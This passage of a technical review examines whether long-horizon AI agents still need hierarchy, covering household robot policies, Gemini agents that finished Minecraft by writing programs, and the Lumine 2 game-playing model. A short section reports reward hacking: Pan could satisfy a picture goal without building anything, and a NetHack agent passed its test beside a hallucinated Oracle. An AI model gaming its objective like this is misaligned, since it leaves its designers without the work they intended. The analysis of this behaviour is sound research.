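These rules make the 56% hard to compare with π0.5's scores. A robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would finish the room 56% of the time, but it would score 96% if it earned a point for each toy. The comparison with the 9% model is more informative because both models used the same training data for the three chores. The difference therefore came from the pretraining on human behaviour, not from a change in hierarchy.

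### Knowing what to do and knowing how to do it

A robot in a new home has to generalise at both levels. The planner has to infer that dirty clothes go in the laundry basket, not on the bed. The low-level policy has to pick up a spoon it has never seen, or open a drawer with an unusual handle. π0.5 made mistakes at both levels. It sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away, and in some homes it could not manage unfamiliar handles or stiff cabinets.

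The evidence suggests that the planner is the weaker level when the task is new or the planner has had little training with robots. Hi Robot's movements were almost flawless when a human did the planning. In the Gemini tests, a general planner caused about twice as many failures as the action model. π0.7 completed tasks it couldn't finish alone when it was given spoken steps.

For familiar chores in new homes, the low-level policy is probably weaker than the planner. Using a human planner didn't improve π0.5's performance, and Helix 2.5 failed 44% of trials at chores it had practised. The Helix result is weaker evidence, because its success rate doesn't separate bad decisions from bad movements.

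Improving the planner is often easier than teaching a robot a new movement, since a person can teach π0.7 the steps of a new task by talking. *τ0-VLA* (2026) instead tries to improve the choice of subtask by using extra computation and evaluating the candidates with a world model. An unfamiliar movement usually requires new recordings or practice. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) described a service in which developers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application.

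## General agents that finished open-world games

π0.7 needed a person to name each step before it could load an air fryer properly. In late 2026, two teams reported agents that finished open-world games after about a day of play with nobody directing the steps. Four agents running Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind language model, beat Minecraft by writing programs. Lumine 2, a model that watches the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse actions, completed the main story of the role-playing game *Cyberpunk 2077*. Neither has a separate high-level policy trained by reinforcement learning, as HIRO does, which raises the question of whether long tasks still need an explicit hierarchy.

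### Beating Minecraft with programs

Getting a diamond is an early step towards finishing Minecraft. The player must also build a portal to a region called the Nether, collect materials from the monsters there, and craft them into twelve Eyes of Ender. The eyes open a second portal, in an underground stronghold, which leads to the End, where the Ender Dragon lives. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

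Each agent controlled one character in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. The agents acted through Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a program read the game's state and perform basic actions such as digging a block or crafting an item. One paragraph of their instructions made defeating the dragon the only criterion for success and left them to divide the work. The other instructions, which applied to any environment, were to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

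Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one that walks to given coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. It ran the program and read the text output, which gave the character's position, health and inventory, or an error message. Then it wrote the next program.

| Time into the run | What the team had done |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | Opened a portal to the Nether |
| 5 h 30 min | Stored 15 ender pearls, one of the two ingredients for the eyes |
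| 10 h 46 min | Calculated where the stronghold was |
| 13 h 17 min | Opened the portal to the End |
| About 21 h | Worked out why the dragon kept recovering its health |
| 27 h 14 min | Defeated the dragon |

By then the agents had run 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Death is a much smaller setback here than in NetHack, because the character reappears and teammates can pick up what it dropped. Using the model up to the win cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices.

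### How a program resembles an option

A Mineflayer program has rough equivalents of an option's three parts. The agent runs it when the situation seems suitable, the code issues a series of basic actions and can branch on what it finds, and it ends when the task is done or a time limit expires. The agent sets this limit, which defaults to 60 seconds.

The programs shortened the horizon, as options do. The run lasted about two million game steps, at 20 steps a second, but each agent ran only about 700 programs, or one for every 2,800 steps. If every call to the language model counts as a decision, including calls for thinking and note-taking, each agent made about 6,000 decisions, which is still fewer than one for every 300 steps.

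Switching between programs also caused problems, as switching between options does. A program that ran out of time could leave code running that might interfere with the next one. The agents wrote a counter that makes leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs refer to it.

The agents acquired and chose their programs differently from options. Sutton and colleagues assume a fixed set of options, and an agent learns the value of each by trying it many times. The Gemini agents had no fixed set or table of values. They wrote programs for each situation and rewrote them after failures, and rewards from the game never changed the model's network. Ordinary Q-learning lowers an option's estimated value slightly when it fails, whereas the agents could read a failed program's error and replace the faulty line, so a single failure could be enough to fix it. This often helped, since 22%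 of the programs ended in an error.

Writing new programs also shrinks the expressiveness gap, because the agent isn't limited to prepared skills. It is still limited by the library and by the time it takes to write programs. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, while its agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing.

### Subtasks that nobody supplied

Finding the stronghold shows how an agent can create a subtask that was on no list. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, which gives a direction but no distance. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded the position of each every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where their paths would cross:

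P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the places where it threw the eyes, u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances. Each position on a flat map has two coordinates, so this gives two equations with two unknowns. The lines crossed about 1,280 metres from the first throw and 43 metres from the real portal room.

This subtask produces a pair of coordinates, so the milestone rewards in MineRL, which track items entering the inventory, would not have registered it. Later, the agent carrying all twelve eyes drowned. Two agents told a third where the eyes lay and when they would disappear, and it recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. A fixed list like Dreamer 4's would not have covered this recovery.

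The dragon fight took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts they wrote rules, such as approaching the dragon only while it perches. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one.

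Until then, the agents had been repeating a subtask while the crystals erased their progress. Fighting more skilfully would have helped less than changing the situation, as with the persistent failures in HiSTEVE's long tasks.

The instructions contained neither idea, but both are standard advice among Minecraft players, and Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a lot about the game from its training data. The agents could also search the web, though none of their programs or chat messages referred to a web source. They probably did not invent triangulation, but they recognised when it was useful and turned it into working code. They took about eight hours in the End to apply the well-known fact about the crystals, so having knowledge in the training data did not ensure that an agent used it at the right moment.

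### Programs as stored skills

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, also wrote Mineflayer programs. It stored programs in a skill library for later use, and an automatic curriculum set its next task. Faldor and colleagues note that the long-task results reported for such agents centre on the tools a player makes early in the game, up to diamond ones.

The Gemini agents had no such library or curriculum, but they built something like the library. They kept 42 helper functions from one program to the next, including one that keeps a character afloat in water. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting. The four agents later wrote 655 programs containing a helper function with the workaround. A general instruction to build reusable tools was enough to get the agents to store and share skills. But Gemini 4 Argon is a far stronger model than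 any available in 2023, so we can't determine how much the explicit library contributed to Voyager by comparing the two.

Two other projects have reported killing the dragon, both with more structure than the Gemini run. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools, which work much like handwritten options. The other paired a planner with a model that selects actions, and played in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. The Gemini run therefore shows that an agent can finish the game without handwritten skills, but not that it plays better without them.

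### What made the run easier

Faldor and colleagues describe one run, the first they launched, so it gives little information about how often the agents would succeed. The run used Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a character. The server also restarted six times from a recent save.

The agents' access to the game matters most for the comparison with other Minecraft agents. Mineflayer reports every block and creature nearby, including ore behind solid rock, and exposes the dragon's internal state. Its pathfinding plugin plans routes around obstacles. Together these replace most of what a low-level policy does in Dreamer 4 or HiSTEVE. The four agents had diamonds within two hours, while Dreamer 4, searching through tunnels by sight, rarely found one in an hour.

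Faldor and colleagues regard playing from pixels as much harder. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Gemini-based agent that plays 3D games from pixels. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes a trade-off in testing new games. An agent that reads the game's internal state needs no special training and can start on an unreleased game, but an agent with a trained control policy can also handle combat that depends on fast reactions.

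### Lumine 2

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent of the second type, trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. Its predecessor, described in *Lumine* (2025), had completed the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail* without any training on that game.

| Game | What Lumine 2 finished | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Cyberpunk 2077* | Main story | 23.7 hours |
| *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* | Main story | About 23 hours |
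| *Genshin Impact* | The storyline of the first region, from a new account | 14.3 hours |

It also completed the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that it had not trained on. An average player needs about 27.3 hours to finish the base game's story (Faisal, 2026, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*).

Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) summarises the developers' technical description. Lumine 2 is a single network with 9.7 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It receives five screenshots a second, along with a prompt for the game and a task instruction, and outputs one keyboard or mouse action every 200 milliseconds. At that rate, 23.7 hours of play takes about 427,000 actions. In its recommended mode, the network also writes out reasoning before an action when needed, while another mode outputs only actions.

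The model has two kinds of memory. One holds the last 24 seconds of play (120 frames), and the other holds up to 15 earlier passages of reasoning, reaching back several minutes. A custom program manages both during long sessions. The model runs on the same consumer graphics card as the game.

Lumine 2 has no separate planner and no templates like HiSTEVE's, so any subtask level would have to be in its reasoning. Reasoning passages stay in its memory for several minutes, so a sentence such as "get to the car and follow the marker" could guide hundreds of actions, as a subtask does in π0.5. But the model determines when to write these passages, and they need not name a subtask or specify when it ends.

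### The game as a planner

The games themselves supply much of the missing structure. *Cyberpunk 2077* and similar games normally show the current objective on the screen and mark its location on the map. When the player completes it, the next objective appears. The main story is therefore a sequence of subtasks, each with a visible end, and the agent can read its next subtask from the screen instead of having to remember it.

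Saved games also keep failures from compounding. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at each of a story's 200 objectives would almost never finish if one failure ended the game. If it could reload after each failure, it would finish after about 400 attempts on average. Completion time is therefore weak evidence of how reliable individual subtasks are, and Faisal notes that the developers did not publish success rates for each game or the number of retries.

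Finishing *Phantom Liberty* shows that the agent didn't need to memorise the story. The expansion has new places, characters and missions, but it keeps the controls, the interface and most of the rules of the base game, so it mainly tests whether the agent can handle new layouts and new combinations of known subtasks. Games absent from training change more of the rules. The developers report that Lumine 2 made hours of progress in such games, including *Honkai: Star Rail*, but this is a weaker result than finishing one.

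Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck. The recurring failures involve memory of images and text, and in-context learning, which means picking up new information during play without changing the network. The memory design may explain these failures. If a subtitle gives a door code and the agent doesn't write it down, the frames that contained it are gone after 24 seconds. A written note lasts only while it is among the last 15 passages. On-screen objectives partly compensate, but they don't repeat everything a player has to remember.

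Performance also differs between games. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, describes the agent as rather clumsy at times.

### A picture as the goal

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that plays Minecraft. Unlike Lumine 2, which can write down its goal, Pan needs no text. A user gives it an image of how the game should look, such as one showing a longer cobblestone wall or a house with a wooden floor, and Pan tries to make the game match. Pan is a goal-conditioned policy in the strict sense, with no higher level to break the goal into subgoals.

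Pantograph trains mostly on internet videos, which contain neither rewards nor records of which keys the player pressed. It makes up for the missing rewards with hindsight relabelling, which HIRO's successors also used on the ant. This treats a later frame of each video as the goal for the earlier part, so every video counts as a successful attempt to reach that frame.

From these examples the model learns a value function V(s, g), roughly the probability that the goal frame g appears at some point after the current state s. It also learns to predict the next frame for a player pursuing that goal. It then learns which actions to take from a smaller set of recordings with known actions. Pantograph argues that learning goals this way during the main training, rather than in a later stage, helps the model reach goals it has never seen.

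Pantograph also makes an argument that bears directly on hierarchy. With a good value function, a long problem becomes a series of one-step problems, because the agent only has to choose the action that leads to the state with the highest value:

a = the action that maximises Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, g)

If the values were exact, the agent would need no subtasks, however distant the goal. But learned values contain errors, which matter more when the goal is further away. Suppose the chance of reaching a goal rises steadily from 20% to 100% over ten minutes of good play, or 12,000 game steps. Each good step raises the chance by only 0.007 percentage points. If the estimates are off by one percentage point, the agent can't tell good steps from bad ones until about 150 of them have added up. If the same rise takes ten seconds, each good step adds 0.4 points, and the agent can tell the difference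 after two or three steps.

The same estimation error therefore does less harm when the goal is nearer. This fits the experiments of Park and colleagues, in which flat goal-conditioned agents failed to reach distant goals despite training on a billion recorded steps. Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects and build structures in places it has never seen, but these tasks are much shorter than finishing the game.

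When a goal is given as a picture, an agent can also match the picture without doing the intended task. Pantograph discusses reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an agent asked for a longer wall could find a spot where an existing wall fills the view in the same way, because the value function compares frames and a frame shows only part of the world. Similarly, the NetHack agent passed its test by standing next to a hallucinated Oracle.

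### Unnecessary, or inside the model?

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that hierarchy helped agents that started with no knowledge, and is now unnecessary. Two of the usual reasons for it, better exploration and reusable skills, are now much weaker. A model trained on thousands of hours of human play already tries whole behaviours, and pretrained networks reuse skills without a list of them. *NitroGen*, which trained one network to turn game images into gamepad actions, reports success rates on unseen games up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. DreamerV3 adds some support because it found diamonds with a single policy and no human recordings, though its rewards marked every subtask.

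On the second reading, the hierarchy has moved inside the pretrained models. The people in the recordings pursued subtasks, and people who wrote about the games described those subtasks. A network trained to imitate them may also learn to keep track of a subtask and move on when it is complete. Tests of π0.5 lend this some support, because training on subtask labels helped the robot even when it didn't write out a subtask while working. However, HiSTEVE more than doubled success on long tasks by adding a planning layer above an unchanged player, so not every pretrained model has learned enough planning to do without one.

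Part of the disagreement is over what "hierarchy" means. If it means a second network with its own training, none of these agents has it, and they have gone much further than the agents that did. If it means decisions that commit the agent to many actions at a time, the Gemini agents depend on it entirely, since they acted only through programs. Lumine 2 is harder to classify because it is unclear whether its written goals control what it does.

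An observer can divide almost any competent behaviour into subtasks, such as a trip into "leave the house" and "walk to the shop". The second reading is therefore informative only if the network contains something that stays the same during a subtask, changes when the next subtask begins, and alters the agent's behaviour when an experimenter changes it.

### Experiments that would separate them

Researchers could run the following tests with existing agents.

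| Experiment | If hierarchy is unnecessary | If it has moved inside |
|---|---|---|
| Run Lumine 2 on the same missions with and without written reasoning | Similar results at every length | Results without reasoning fall behind as missions get longer |
| Replace the goal in its reasoning during play | It ignores the new goal and follows the screen | It pursues the new goal |
| Look for the current subtask in the network's internal activity and change it | No stable signal, or no effect on behaviour | The agent switches subtask |
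| Limit the Gemini agents to programs of a few seconds | Slower play but similar progress | Much less progress on the later steps |

The first experiment is the easiest, since Lumine 2 already has an action-only mode and its developers have released the weights. But a result that favours the first reading would need careful interpretation, because a network trained with written reasoning may have learned to keep track of its goal without writing it, as π0.5 apparently did. A stricter comparison would train another version on the same gameplay with all the reasoning removed.

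The experiments on Lumine 2 would also have to control for the help the game gives players. If the experimenter hides the objective text and map markers, any planning has to come from the agent. An agent that finished the story only when the markers were visible would be relying on a hierarchy written by the game's designers, whichever interpretation of its network is correct.

To test whether a separate planner still helps, researchers should compare the same model with and without one, using the same recordings and amount of computation, on tasks of different lengths. If the planner's advantage stays constant, that would suggest it supplies useful knowledge, whereas an advantage that grows with task length would suggest that the network can't yet manage long sequences by itself. The comparison would need many trials, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% could succeed on a single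 attempt and appear to have solved the task.

Changing the game's rules would help show whether the agents are planning or following remembered advice. In a Minecraft world with new recipes and a dragon that heals differently, the Gemini agents could still write programs, but the guides in their training data would mislead them. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their run can't show whether the agents could play a game they had never seen. An agent that found the new recipes, dropped its old plan and built a new sequence of subtasks would be planning for itself, whether the subtasks appeared in its code, its notes or only inside its network.
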